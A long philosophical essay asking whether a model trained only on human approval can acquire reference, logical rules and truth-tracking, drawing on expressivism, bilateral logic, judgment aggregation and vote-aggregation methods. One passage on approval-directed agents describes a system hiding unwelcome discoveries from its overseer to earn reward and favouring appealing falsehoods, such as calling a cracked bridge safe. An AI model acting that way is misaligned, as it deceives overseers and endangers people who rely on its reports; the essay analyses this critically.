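Borrowed reference is the most available route to meaning for a pure approval model, though it depends on where the sentences in its data came from. If English speakers wrote them, the words already have a history of use. The system has also learned to use words as its judges do, because they will not approve of sentences that misuse them, and this partly substitutes for a person's willingness to defer to other speakers. If instead a machine had shuffled letters at random and the judges had rated the results, nobody would have *used* those words before the system did. The judges would still have read the strings as English, and their ratings would depend on how they read them. The literature on names is about people talking to people, so it offers little guidance on whether being read in this way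 is enough to give a word its reference.

If the borrowing succeeds, "The bridge is safe" has its ordinary truth condition when the system outputs it, and the sentence is false if a girder has cracked. This holds even if the internal state that produced the sentence was only about the judges and predicted them perfectly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that the sentence means nothing in the system's output, but they still allow that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from such outputs. A driver who reads the sentence as English can go to the bridge and check whether it is true.

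## Whether logic can be built from acceptance and rejection

A system can reason badly even if the words it outputs, such as "bridge" and "safe", keep their ordinary meanings. To reason well, it has to respect the logic of "if", "and" and "not", which mainly rule out certain combinations of sentences. An approval model has only a record of what people liked, and people like sentences for many reasons besides their logic.

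### Telling "if" from "and"

Abram Demski's worry about association began as an objection to a common theory of communication, which holds that a signal means whatever a hearer can probabilistically infer from it. Demski thinks this theory leaves out literal meaning. In one example, Alice wonders why she never sees Cedrick any more, and Bob tells her that Cedrick is married now. Alice will infer that the marriage keeps Cedrick away, although Bob hasn't said so. If the meaning includes every probable inference, there is no way to distinguish what Bob said from what he hinted. There is also no way to distinguish "a implies b" from "a, and also b" if the same people nearly always endorse both.

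Suppose 100 judges consider two sentences, "If the bridge is safe, lorries may cross" and "The bridge is safe, and lorries may cross". Ninety think that the bridge is safe and that lorries may cross, so they accept both sentences. The other ten think the bridge is unsafe, so they reject the "and" sentence. They can still accept the "if" sentence, because they agree that lorries could use the bridge if it were safe. If all ten do, the "if" sentence gets 100 approvals and the "and" sentence gets 90.

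A system trained only on these totals learns that one sentence is a little more popular than the other. To learn anything about "if", it needs data showing that the ten judges who make the difference reject "The bridge is safe". Even that data would leave out the most important fact about "if", which is that you cannot consistently accept the "if" sentence, accept that the bridge is safe, and reject that lorries may cross. None of the 100 judges thinks that the bridge is safe but closed to lorries, so the ratings don't show whether such a judge would reject the "if" sentence or accept it as a platitude that everybody likes.

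More sentences would help, because "if" appears in thousands of them, and some judges will accept the first part of some of these sentences and reject the second. One reader of Demski's argument pointed out that people understand "maroon hexagon" the first time they hear it because they already know both words. Similarly, a system that has seen how judges treat "if" in many sentences could predict how they will treat it in a new one. The system can therefore tell "if" from "and" by association, provided that it sees each judge's pattern of answers and the judges disagree often enough. But it still learns a regularity in what people accept, and a rule of inference has to apply even to people who break it.

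Another reader suggested asking speakers whether they agree with a sentence, instead of counting how often they say it. People seldom volunteer "If the bridge is safe, lorries may cross" when they think the bridge is about to fall down, but they may well agree with it if asked. An approval model's data are already somewhat like this, because judges respond to sentences they are given. But much depends on what the judges think they are being asked. For example, Alice may agree that Cedrick is married but dislike hearing it. The reader also conceded that the method fails when speakers are systematically wrong.

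A more ambitious proposal starts from the fact that people hold one another responsible for what they assert. They could not enforce everything a sentence suggests, because too few sentences would be left to describe every situation. If the norms also changed with people's expectations, they would never become stable. So people enforce only some of a sentence's associations, and those are its literal meaning. They have reason to choose associations that combine well, because then someone can use claims from several speakers in one chain of reasoning. On this view, Bob has broken a norm if Cedrick is single. If Cedrick is married but stays away because he has moved to another town, Bob has only been misleading. Ratings could reflect this difference if judges treated the two faults differently, but a system that gets one number per answer would get a lower score in both cases.

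### What happens to an attitude inside an "if"

Philosophers of ethics faced a closely related difficulty decades earlier. Expressivists hold that "Lying is wrong" expresses an attitude, usually disapproval, and gets its meaning from that attitude rather than from describing lying the way "Grass is green" describes grass. If they are right, people already reason with sentences that get their meaning from approval and disapproval, so expressivists' attempts to explain this reasoning show what approval would need to support logic.

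In the 1960s, Peter Geach and John Searle independently raised an objection that philosophers now call the Frege–Geach problem, because Geach traced it to Gottlob Frege. It concerns arguments like this one:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

Someone who has no objection to lying can sincerely assert line 2. The "if" cancels whatever attitude "Lying is wrong" would express on its own, just as it cancels a claim of fact. *The Frege Geach Problem*, a handbook chapter, gives the example "If the cat is on Matt, he'll get hives", which does not describe the cat as being on Matt. But an argument of this form (modus ponens) is valid only if the repeated words mean the same thing each time. If "Lying is wrong" gets its meaning from expressing disapproval, and it expresses none in line 2, its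 meaning seems to change between lines, which would make the argument invalid.

The difficulty carries over to ratings. A judge who approves "The bridge is safe" is responding to that sentence alone. When the same words appear after "if", she responds to the longer sentence and need not judge whether the bridge is safe. A system that has learned a score for the short sentence needs another rule to work out what it contributes to the long one.

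Mark Schroeder's survey *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* (2008) credits R. M. Hare with the reply that shaped all the later work. "This is green" and "This is not green" are true under different conditions, but "green" means the same thing in both, and "not" changes the conditions under which the sentence is true. Hare, who held that to call something good is to commend it, thought that speech acts such as commending could work similarly. Each logical word would have a rule that takes the speech acts suited to the parts of a sentence and gives the one suited to the whole. Later expressivists have looked for rules of the same kind for attitudes. Schroeder points out that a rule that turned every sentence into a promise to get married before July would fit Hare's description but would be useless as an account of "not". The right rule has to explain why a sentence and its negation conflict,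 and why someone who accepts lines 1 and 2 has to accept line 3.

Simon Blackburn proposed a rule for "if" in the 1980s. On his account, "If stealing is wrong, then murder is wrong" expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes: disapproving of stealing but not of murder. A woman who accepts this sentence but has that combination of attitudes disapproves of her own state of mind. She is under pressure to change something, and she could do so by starting to disapprove of murder.

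Mark van Roojen showed in 1996 that this explanation implies that some invalid arguments are valid. On Blackburn's account, the sentence "It is wrong to disapprove of stealing and not disapprove of murder" expresses exactly the same attitude as the "if" sentence, so it should support the same inference. But that sentence and "Stealing is wrong" do not together entail that murder is wrong. Someone who accepts both and doesn't disapprove of murder is failing by her own standards, like a person who thinks murder is wrong and commits one anyway, but she isn't contradicting herself.

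Van Roojen's objection also applies to having judges mark down inconsistent sets of answers, an obvious way to get logic out of an approval model. Judges might dislike a system that outputs "The bridge is safe" and "If the bridge is safe, lorries may cross" but denies that lorries may cross. They might equally dislike one that praises a bridge and then insults its builder. If the system receives only the fact that people disliked a combination, that signal doesn't distinguish contradiction from rudeness. The system would need to infer the difference from how dislike varies with the wording of the combinations, and it could succeed only as far as the judges' dislikes followed logic.

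### Three kinds of "no"

Since the 1990s the argument has centred on "not", which ought to be the easiest case. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, builds on an observation by Nicholas Unwin. There are three places to put a "not" in "Jon thinks that murdering is wrong":

- Jon does not think that murdering is wrong.
- Jon thinks that murdering is not wrong.
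- Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong.

Jon may merely lack the view that murder is wrong, or he may think that murder is permissible, or that it is a duty. An expressivist who replaces "thinks that murdering is wrong" with "disapproves of murdering" can describe only two of these possibilities. Jon can fail to disapprove of murdering, or he can disapprove of not murdering, but no arrangement of "not" and "disapproves" expresses the view that murder is permissible.

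Ratings of sentences have the same gap. Suppose Ada has never thought about a bridge, Bashir thinks nobody has enough evidence to call it safe or unsafe, and Clara has seen a crack in it. None of them likes the sentence "The bridge is safe". Ada doesn't rate it, Bashir dislikes both it and "The bridge is not safe" equally, and Clara dislikes it but likes "The bridge is not safe". On a website with only a "like" button, all three leave the same record on "The bridge is safe". A "dislike" button would distinguish Ada from the other two, but distinguishing Bashir from Clara also requires their ratings of "The bridge is not safe".

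An expressivist can fill the gap by naming another attitude. Perhaps thinking that murder is not wrong is *tolerating* murder. Schroeder objects that this doesn't explain why it is inconsistent to tolerate murder and disapprove of it, if these are just two separate attitudes. We can explain the inconsistency in the case of belief. It is inconsistent to believe both that grass is green and that it is not, because the two things believed conflict and belief is the kind of attitude that is inconsistent to hold toward conflicting things. Intention seems to be another. Wondering is not, since anybody can wonder both whether grass is green and whether it isn't.

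Schroeder proves that disapproval cannot explain the conflict in this way. Suppose that "Whistling is not wrong" expressed disapproval of some act, x. To explain why the sentence conflicts with "Whistling is wrong", x would have to be incompatible with whistling. By the same reasoning, "Not whistling is not wrong" would express disapproval of some act, y, that is incompatible with *not* whistling. Anyone doing x is therefore not whistling and anyone doing y is whistling, so x and y are incompatible. If it is inconsistent to disapprove of two incompatible acts, then it would be inconsistent to think that neither whistling nor not whistling is wrong, which most of us do think.

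Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accepted a new attitude for every logical construction, with each attitude defined by the others it conflicts with. Schroeder objects that they have listed what needs explaining and given no reason to believe that attitudes with these properties exist. An approval model that learned a separate score for every complex sentence would face much the same objection. It might score "The bridge is safe" high and "The bridge is not safe" low, but nothing in the scores would explain why both should not be high.

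### Schroeder's repair and its price

Schroeder's own solution divides disapproval into two parts: a general positive attitude, which he calls *being for*, and what that attitude is directed at. On his account, to think murder wrong is to be for blaming people for murder. This leaves a place for the missing "not", because Jon can be for *not* blaming people for murder. Tolerance and disapproval then conflict for the same reason that contrary intentions do, because one person cannot both blame and not blame people for the same thing.

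The rules for longer sentences follow the same plan. If sentence A expresses being for α and sentence B expresses being for β, then

- "not A" expresses being for not-α;
- "A and B" expresses being for α and β;
- "A or B" expresses being for α or β.

Schroeder treats "if A then B" as "not A or B", which lets him explain why Geach's argument is valid. Someone who accepts line 1 is for blaming for lying. If she accepts line 2, she is for either not blaming for lying or blaming for getting one's brother to lie. If she also denies line 3, she is for not blaming for getting one's brother to lie. Nobody could do all three things she is for, so her attitudes are inconsistent.

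The solution works for a language in which every sentence is about right and wrong, but ordinary speech mixes these with matters of fact. "The bridge is unsafe or the inspector was wrong to close it" joins something we believe to something that, on this theory, we are *for*, and the rule for "or" needs the same attitude on both sides. An expressivist could treat belief itself as a kind of being for, but that is a large claim about the mind to accept just to explain "or". Schroeder also leaves tense and words such as "might" for further work. In his book *Being For* (2008), he says it is far from clear that expressivism even could be true.

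Other philosophers think Schroeder asks too much of expressivists. Baker and Woods argue in *How Expressivists Can and Should Explain Inconsistency* (2015) that theories based on truth face almost exactly parallel problems, and that expressivists can draw on a far wider range of conflicts between attitudes than he allows. Bex-Priestley and Gamester propose in *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem* (2023) that expressivists explain what it is to *think* that two moral sentences are inconsistent, without first explaining what makes them inconsistent.

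In Schroeder's system, the logic of the attitude "being for" comes from its contents. A person cannot both blame and not blame someone for the same thing, so being for blaming conflicts with being for not blaming. An approval model built this way would need contents that already have logical relations to one another before its attitude could inherit those relations.

### Rules for accepting and rejecting

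Bilateral logic starts from acceptance and rejection. Its founding idea, from a 1996 paper by Timothy Smiley, is that a person can ask herself a question such as "Is the bridge safe?" and accept the sentence "The bridge is safe" by answering "Yes!" or reject it by answering "No!". Rejection applies to a whole sentence, so it can't go inside an "if". "If is the bridge safe? No!, then lorries must go round" makes no sense. The word "not" can go inside an "if", so it differs from rejection, although rules connect the two.

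Incurvati and Schlöder, in *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, set out these rules, several of which come from Smiley and Ian Rumfitt. With +A for accepting A and −A for rejecting it, the main ones are:

- +A and −A are incoherent together.
- If +A would lead to incoherence, infer −A. If −A would lead to incoherence, infer +A.
- From +(if A then B) and +A, infer +B.
- From +(not A), infer −A. From +A, infer −(not A).

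Suppose a judge accepts "If the bridge is safe, lorries may cross" and rejects "Lorries may cross". If she also accepted "The bridge is safe", she would have to accept "Lorries may cross" by the rule for "if". She has already rejected that, so to stay coherent she has to reject "The bridge is safe". This reasoning doesn't use the word "not". Smiley took inferences like this as evidence that rejecting a sentence is not simply accepting its negation.

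No real judge draws every conclusion that these rules permit, since a single sentence has infinitely many consequences. Incurvati and Schlöder therefore take the rules to describe a judge's commitments. A judge who accepts both "The north bridge is safe" and "The south bridge is safe" may never have considered the two joined by "and". But if asked about the combined sentence, she must accept it or admit a mistake.

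They also argue that rejection can be weak. Suppose Alice claims that X or Y will win an election, and Bob rejects this because he thinks Z might win. Bob has not accepted that neither X nor Y will win. If Z later drops out, he can accept Alice's claim without having changed his mind. Acceptance is more stable, because giving it up requires a change of mind. So −A does not by itself lead to +(not A). Accepting "not A" amounts to rejecting the weaker sentence "It might be that A".

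The same caution applies to a thumbs-down. A judge may mark down "The bridge will reopen on Monday or Tuesday" because she thinks Wednesday is also possible. A system that took her to accept "The bridge will not reopen on Monday or Tuesday" would attribute to her a claim she has not made.

To handle "wrong", Incurvati and Schlöder add a rule that connects accepting "Murder is wrong" with disapproving of murder, in both directions. Because "wrong" is part of the sentence that somebody accepts or rejects, it can be negated within that sentence, so they do not need a separate attitude of tolerance. They develop this approach at length in their 2023 book *Reasoning with Attitude*.

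Schroeder would ask why accepting and rejecting the same sentence should be incoherent. Incurvati and Schlöder answer that every theory has to start with some conflict that it doesn't explain. Schroeder starts with the conflict between a sentence and its negation, and the fact that beliefs conflict when their contents do, while Incurvati and Schlöder start with the conflict between yes and no, which we can observe in how people answer questions. This seems a fair answer, but it works only if acceptance and rejection really do conflict.

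One can go further and define good argument itself in these terms. Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024), which expounds work by Ulf Hlobil and Robert Brandom, counts an argument as good when it is incoherent to accept all its premises while rejecting its conclusion. The meaning of "if" then comes from a single rule, which works in both directions:

- It is incoherent to accept some background premises while rejecting "if A then B" exactly when it is incoherent to accept those premises, accept A as well, and reject B.

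Modus ponens follows in two steps:

1. It is incoherent to accept "if A then B" while rejecting that very sentence, since nobody can coherently accept and reject the same thing.
2. Let "if A then B" be the only background premise and apply the rule to step 1. The result is that it is incoherent to accept "if A then B", accept A, and reject B.

Neither the derivation nor the rule for "not" mentions truth. Under that rule, A is a good conclusion from some premises exactly when adding "not A" to them would be incoherent. A good deal of logic can therefore be built from acceptance and rejection, provided that the two attitudes exclude each other.

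### Learning a logical operation from reward

A learner can come to behave as if it followed such rules without being told them. In *Using Logic to Evolve More Logic*, LaCroix (2019) simulated very simple players who learned the logical operation NAND, or "not both", from reward alone. NAND gives "false" when both inputs are true and "true" otherwise. It is of special interest to logicians because every operation that depends only on whether its inputs are true or false can be built from it.

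The basic game has two senders and a receiver. Each sender sees one of the inputs and sends one of two signals, which mean nothing at the start. The receiver sees both signals and answers "true" or "false". Each player chooses by drawing a ball from an urn that matches what that player has just seen. If the answer matches the truth table for NAND, each player adds another ball of the kind just drawn, so successful choices become more likely. There is no penalty for a wrong answer.

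LaCroix ran the game 1,000 times, with a million plays each. On average, the players were right in about 91 per cent of plays. In roughly a quarter of the runs, however, they seem to have got stuck with the receiver always answering "true". This works three times out of four, so the players had little pressure to learn the remaining case.

The players did better when they could build on simpler skills. In another version of the game, the receiver had already mastered operations on a single input, such as "always answer true" and "reverse the input", and only had to learn when to use each. For "not both", the receiver should answer "true" if the first input is false and reverse the second input if the first is true. Average success rose to about 94 per cent, and the players failed to find the full solution in only about 8 per cent of runs.

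LaCroix describes how logical abilities *could* evolve, not how they did. The most important point for an approval model is that the game rewarded correct answers. If the reward had come from judges who liked hearing "true", always answering "true" would have been the best strategy. The game also presented all four combinations of inputs equally often. Had both inputs been true in only one play out of a hundred, always giving the same answer could have succeeded 99 per cent of the time. The problem was more extreme with the 100 judges of the bridge, because the case that matters most for "if" never arose among them.

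### Why recorded approval breaks the rules

Acceptance and rejection support logic because they exclude each other, but a single judge can both like and dislike the same thing. Beddor argues in *Moral and Epistemic Evaluations* that approval comes in several kinds. In his example, a business mogul can't find a mistake in an argument that she ought to give much of her fortune to charity. From a moral point of view, she approves of giving the money away, but from the point of view of her own interests she disapproves, because she wants a new jet. Beddor thinks there is also an epistemic kind of approval, which we give to good inquiry and well-founded belief.

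A judge who reads "The bridge is unsafe" may approve of it as a well-supported claim and dislike it as bad news. She would be incoherent only if she accepted and rejected the sentence in the same respect, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't show which respect she was judging. The rules of bilateral logic apply to her answers to "Is it so?", and there is no reason to expect them to hold when those answers are mixed with answers to other questions.

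Suppose, though, that every judge answers only the question of whether the sentence is so, and that each of them reasons perfectly. Their combined approval can still be illogical. Let p be "The bridge is safe" and q be "Lorries may cross":

| | p | if p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Judge 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Judge 3 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
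| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Judge 2 thinks that the bridge is safe but that lorries are banned for another reason, such as noise. Judge 3 thinks that a safe bridge would be open to lorries, but that this one isn't safe. Neither has made a logical mistake. Yet a system that perfectly models what most of the judges accept will accept p, accept "if p then q" and reject q, which violates modus ponens. Better data about these judges would not help, because the system already models their views correctly.

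Percentages have the same problem. If 60 per cent of judges approve of one claim and 60 per cent approve of another, the share who approve of the two joined by "and" could be anything from 20 to 60 per cent, even if every judge is perfectly logical. It is 60 if the same people approve of both claims. It is 20 if the two groups overlap as little as possible, because they add up to 120 per cent and so at least 20 per cent of judges must be in both. A system given only the two separate figures can't work out the third. Multiplying them gives 36 per cent, which is right only if people's views on the two claims are unrelated.

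If the system outputs only what more than two-thirds of the judges accept, it avoids the contradiction in the table. If it output all three of p, "if p then q" and "not q", each would lack acceptance from fewer than a third of the judges, so at least one judge would have to accept all three, which a consistent judge can't do. But the system can still miss obvious conclusions. If 70 out of 100 judges accept p and 70 accept "if p then q", as few as 40 may accept q, so the system would output the premises but not the conclusion. If it required unanimity, its outputs would include all their own consequences, but a single doubter could block its output on any subject.

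Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose that there are at least two judges and that they give verdicts on p, on q, on "p and q", and on the negations of these. No method of combining their verdicts can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works whatever the judges think, as long as each judge's own verdicts are complete, consistent and closed under logical consequence.
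- It treats the judges alike, so that the result stays the same if two of them swap opinions.
- Its verdict on each sentence depends only on the judges' verdicts on that sentence, and depends on them in the same way for every sentence.
- Its own verdicts are complete, consistent and closed under logical consequence.

To get logical results, a designer has to give up one of the other conditions or accept gaps. Modelling a single consistent judge would work, but it gives up equal treatment of judges and reproduces all of that judge's errors. Requiring unanimity leaves gaps where judges disagree. Perhaps the most natural choice is to give up treating all sentences alike, and instead take the majority view on a few basic ones and use logic to work out the rest.

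The system's outputs then depend on which sentences the designer chooses as basic. If she picks p and "if p then q" in the example above, the system will output q, which two of the three judges reject. If she picks p and q, the system will accept p and reject q, so it will have to reject "if p then q", which two of the three judges accept. In each case, the system keeps its outputs consistent by going against most of its judges on one sentence.

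A reward model does not have to satisfy the third condition, because it takes the words of a sentence as input and can treat different sentences differently. It could in principle learn to score q highly after scoring p and "if p then q" highly. But if its target is the approval of these three judges, scoring q highly is an error that training will correct. A pure approval model is therefore supposed to reproduce departures from logic that most judges share or that result from their disagreements.

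### What logic would add

To get from approval to logic, a system would need verdicts that distinguish rejecting a sentence from disliking it or giving no response. It would also need a way to work out the verdict on a long sentence from its parts. Most importantly, it would need to forbid certain combinations of verdicts even when people like them. Ratings can supply examples of the first two, but the prohibitions have to override any ratings that conflict with them. A designer could enforce the prohibitions by checking outputs against the rules and withdrawing any that break them. Language models might also learn habits of inference from the arguments in their training text, although experiments would have to determine how reliably they do so.

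Adding logic would not enable such a system to determine which of its basic claims are true. Suppose it asserts that a bridge is safe and that if the bridge is safe, lorries may cross it, but denies that lorries may cross. Logic shows that at least one of these outputs is wrong, but not which one. The rules allow the system to restore consistency by accepting that lorries may cross, denying that the bridge is safe, or giving up the connection between the two.

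Much good reasoning also depends on more than logic. Topos Institute gives the example of inferring that an animal has four legs from the fact that it is a cat. This is normally a good inference, but it fails once we learn that the cat has lost a leg. No rule for "if" or "not" settles when such an inference holds, because that depends on facts about cats. Similarly, a recent safety certificate is a good reason to think that a bridge is safe until somebody reports a crack, and seeing why the report matters more than the certificate requires knowledge of bridges.

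The number of logically consistent sets of answers doubles with each independent yes-or-no question. Suppose a system has to classify each of a bridge's ten girders as sound or cracked. If the condition of one girder implies nothing about the others, there are 1,024 consistent sets of answers, and only one is true. A system with flawless logic could output any of them, and if its judges have never looked at the girders, they will approve whichever set they find plausible.

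## What approval data can and cannot reveal about truth

Suppose the judges do inspect the bridge's ten girders and approve an account only if it matches what they found. A system that predicts their approval well must then, in effect, predict which girders have cracks, because nothing else explains why the judges approve one account and not another. This is the main reason to hope that a model of approval could come to track truth.

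### Predicting judges who check

Christiano's approval-directed agents take whatever action their overseer would rate highest. In an online exchange about this design, one participant argued that an accurate picture of the world helps a system earn reward, so we can expect its picture to keep improving. Another replied that this holds only where accuracy raises approval. If the system discovers something its overseer would rather it had not learned, it earns more reward by hiding the discovery or acting as if it had never made it. One example was a system that finds out that God isn't real.

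The first participant answered that the system's internal picture would still be accurate, even if its outputs concealed part of it. But people can also disapprove of the internal picture. They may not want a bank's system to draw conclusions from an applicant's race, even if this would make its predictions more accurate. So an approval-directed design ensures accuracy, or any other good property, only if every user approves of that property in every case. The two participants disagreed less than they had thought, because the first had been talking about ordinary reward-maximising systems.

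To predict approval well, a system may have to model the facts that judges check, but it does not have to output those facts. This argument also doesn't apply to facts that judges don't check.

### Two causes of approval

Suppose that judges approve of four kinds of claim at these rates:

| | Appealing | Unappealing |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| False | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Truth raises these judges' approval from 0.7 to 0.9 for appealing claims and from 0.2 to 0.6 for unappealing ones, but an appealing falsehood still gets more approval than an unappealing truth. If a girder has cracked and the system has to choose between "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge has a cracked girder", it will say the bridge is safe, because that claim gets 0.7 approval and the true one gets 0.6. It would also say this if the girder were sound, so its answer doesn't depend on the girder's condition.

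A minimum score would not solve the problem. If the system outputs only claims that score above 0.8, it outputs no falsehoods, but it also omits every unappealing truth, including every warning about a crack. If the minimum is 0.5, it outputs the warnings but also the false reassurances.

False claims can even receive higher approval than true ones on average. Suppose that people who write false claims work to make them appealing, so that 90 per cent of false claims are appealing but only 10 per cent of true ones are. True claims then have an average approval of 0.63 and false claims 0.65, although truth raises approval among both appealing and unappealing claims. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Tuning a system for approval could push its outputs towards this pattern, because making a false claim appealing raises its approval by 0.5, while doing the same for a true claim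 raises it by only 0.3.

To separate truth from appeal, a learner needs to see claims that have one without the other. Suppose its data contain only appealing truths, which score 0.9 for approval, and unappealing falsehoods, which score 0.2. The gap could be due to truth, appeal, or any mixture of the two. An appealing falsehood should score 0.2 if truth explains the whole gap and 0.9 if appeal does. The table gives 0.7, but the learner has never seen such a claim. A million more ratings of the same two kinds of claim would only make its estimates of 0.9 and 0.2 more precise.

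Even a learner that sees all four kinds of claim cannot reliably tell the true ones from the false ones if nobody has labelled them. It would find groups of claims at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. It could take the 0.7 group to be appealing falsehoods and the 0.6 group to be unappealing truths, as in the table, or it could swap the two. Both readings fit every number, and in both, truth and appeal each raise approval.

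The learner therefore needs evidence besides the approval rates. For example, other people could rate how pleasant or confident each sentence sounds. The learner could then compare appealing claims only with one another, and conclude that those with an approval rate of 0.9 are true and those with 0.7 are false. This still assumes that only truth and appeal affect approval. If judges also like short sentences and the people rating appeal overlooked this, the learner might mistake brevity for truth.

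### What a crowd of judges adds

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. Suppose that each judge has a 55 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that the judges err independently. A majority of three is right about 57 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 84 per cent. The figure approaches 100 per cent as the number of judges grows, because their errors largely cancel out while the slight lean towards the right answer adds up. A slight lean towards the wrong answer adds up in the same way. If each judge is right 45 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16 per cent of the time.

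The judges in the table are not independent in the way the theorem requires, because they all respond to how appealing a claim is. A judge counts as right if she approves of a true claim or disapproves of a false one. She is right about 90 per cent of appealing truths, 60 per cent of unappealing truths and 80 per cent of unappealing falsehoods, but only 30 per cent of appealing falsehoods. If all four kinds are equally common, she is right 65 per cent of the time.

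If judges with that record were independent, a majority of 101 would be right about 99.9 per cent of the time by Condorcet's formula. The actual majority is right only about three-quarters of the time, because it is right about nearly every claim of the other three kinds but wrong about nearly every appealing falsehood. Adding judges makes appealing falsehoods less likely to be rejected, since a single judge rejects them 30 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 hardly ever does.

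An influence shared by all the judges limits how much adding more judges helps, even if it pushes them towards the truth as often as away from it. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.1, the average of 101 verdicts varies about as much as the average of nine independent ones. Adding more judges could never make the average more stable than that of ten independent verdicts.

### Inferring the answer from disagreement

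A majority vote counts all judges equally. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way of working out which judges to trust without an answer key. They applied it to anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients. Their method assumes that each case has a hidden true label and that each judge has her own error rates, such as how often she calls a sound bridge unsafe. It works roughly as follows:

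1. Guess the labels, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing her verdicts with the guesses.
3. Work out the probability of each label again, giving more weight to the judges who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Agreement between judges can reveal how accurate each one is, even to someone who doesn't know the right answers. Suppose that Dina, Eva and Farid inspect many bridges, half of them safe, and that each inspector is as good at recognising safe bridges as unsafe ones. Dina is right 90 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent. If their errors are independent, Dina will agree with each of the others on 58 per cent of bridges, and Eva and Farid will agree with each other on 52 per cent. An analyst can calculate these rates from the verdicts without knowing which bridges are safe. Only two sets of accuracies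 for Dina, Eva and Farid would produce them: 90, 60 and 60 per cent, or 10, 40 and 40 per cent. If the analyst assumes that inspectors usually do better than chance, she can rule out the second set.

Now suppose Dina calls a bridge unsafe while Eva and Farid call it safe. By majority vote, the bridge is safe. But the probability of these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the bridge is unsafe, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is safe. So the bridge has an 80 per cent chance of being unsafe.

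The method depends on the judges' errors being independent once the true label is fixed, and shared appeal breaks this condition. Suppose many judges, all behaving as in the table, rate equal numbers of the four kinds of claim, and an analyst fits a model with two hidden labels. The best fit puts the claims at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 under one label and only those at 0.2 under the other. If the analyst calls the first label "true", all the appealing falsehoods will be labelled true. The method finds the labels that best explain the judges' agreement, and these may not track truth. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a related model that gives credit for approval from people who usually disagree.

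Another approach asks each judge for her own verdict and for a prediction of how the others will vote. The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, picks the answer that gets more votes than the judges predicted. For example, 70 per cent of judges might accept the appealing falsehood "The bridge is safe" because they have read the builder's brochure, and expect 85 per cent of judges to accept it. The other 30 per cent have read the brochure too, but they have also seen a crack. They know how convincing the brochure is, so they expect 75 per cent to accept the claim. The average prediction is then 82 per cent acceptance and 18 per cent rejection. Since the actual vote is 70 per cent acceptance and 30 per cent rejection, rejection is more popular than predicted, and the rule rejects the claim even though a large majority accepts it.

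The rule works here because the judges who know about the crack can also predict the common mistake, whereas those who make the mistake don't know they are missing anything. The theory behind the rule assumes that judges answer honestly and reason well from a shared understanding of what evidence people might have. The rule can fail when the minority has heard a false rumour instead of seeing a crack. Suppose the bridge is sound, and the 90 per cent of judges who say so expect 98 per cent to agree. The 10 per cent who believe the rumour know that few others have heard it, and expect 85 per cent to call the bridge safe. On average, the judges predict that about 97 per cent will say "safe", so "unsafe" is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it. The rule also needs the judges' predictions, which a record of likes doesn't contain.

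### Learning meaning from perfect verdicts

These methods don't need a sentence's meaning to label it correctly. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much meaning a system could learn from verdicts that are never wrong. Its model is based on how programmers often test code, by asserting that two expressions have the same value. The system can check whether any two expressions, such as "4" and "2+2", are equal in any context, and it always gets the right answer. It must then give each expression a representation. It succeeds if a second program, which can't make such checks, can use the representations to tell whether two expressions are equal in a given context.

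If each expression keeps the same value wherever it makes sense, a simple method can assign two expressions the same number exactly when their values are equal. For each expression, the system goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the expression, and records the position of the first that does. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the expression itself.

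In many languages, though, an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues prove that no method works for one class of such languages. Each language in the class has a fixed number M, which the system isn't told, and a function that tests whether a given number n is less than M. If M is infinite, the result is always true. But a system that has tried every n up to 1,000 and always got "true" can't rule out that M is 1,001. It has to stop asking eventually, and some value of M will then make its representation wrong. This problem doesn't arise if the system knows M in advance. If the designer puts a limit on n, the system can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range.

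The result depends on what counts as success. An earlier version of the paper required a representation to determine an expression's value in every possible context at once, which was sometimes impossible even for a system with perfect knowledge of the language. The later version gives the second program the context. Merrill and colleagues expect natural languages to be harder, but they do not claim to have proved anything about them.

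Even the successful method learns only which expressions are equal. In a language whose sentences are all either true or false, it could sort the sentences into two groups without showing which group is true. Dina's, Eva's and Farid's agreement rates left the same kind of doubt. The values in the model also depend only on the surrounding text, but whether "The bridge is safe" is true depends on the condition of the bridge.

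An appendix considers text by many authors with different beliefs, where an assertion appears if at least one of them would make it. Even infinitely many such assertions may not be enough to determine which expressions are equivalent. A website that records only whether anyone liked a sentence would have similar data.

### Entailment from the habits of speakers

Real text comes with no perfect verdicts, but what people choose to say depends partly on logic. After "I have two cats", nobody is likely to add "I don't have a cat", which would be a contradiction, or "I have a cat", which would be pointless. William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen turned the second observation into a theorem in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022). They assume speakers who follow principles from the philosopher Paul Grice. Having said x, such a speaker adds y with a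 probability that rises with the information y would give the listener and falls with the effort of saying it. Sentence x then entails sentence y exactly when

P(x, then y) / P(x, then stop) = P(y, then y) / P(y, then stop)

For x to entail y, y has to be as redundant after x as it would be after y itself. A model that had perfectly learned how often such speakers produce each text would therefore contain enough information to determine which sentences entail which.

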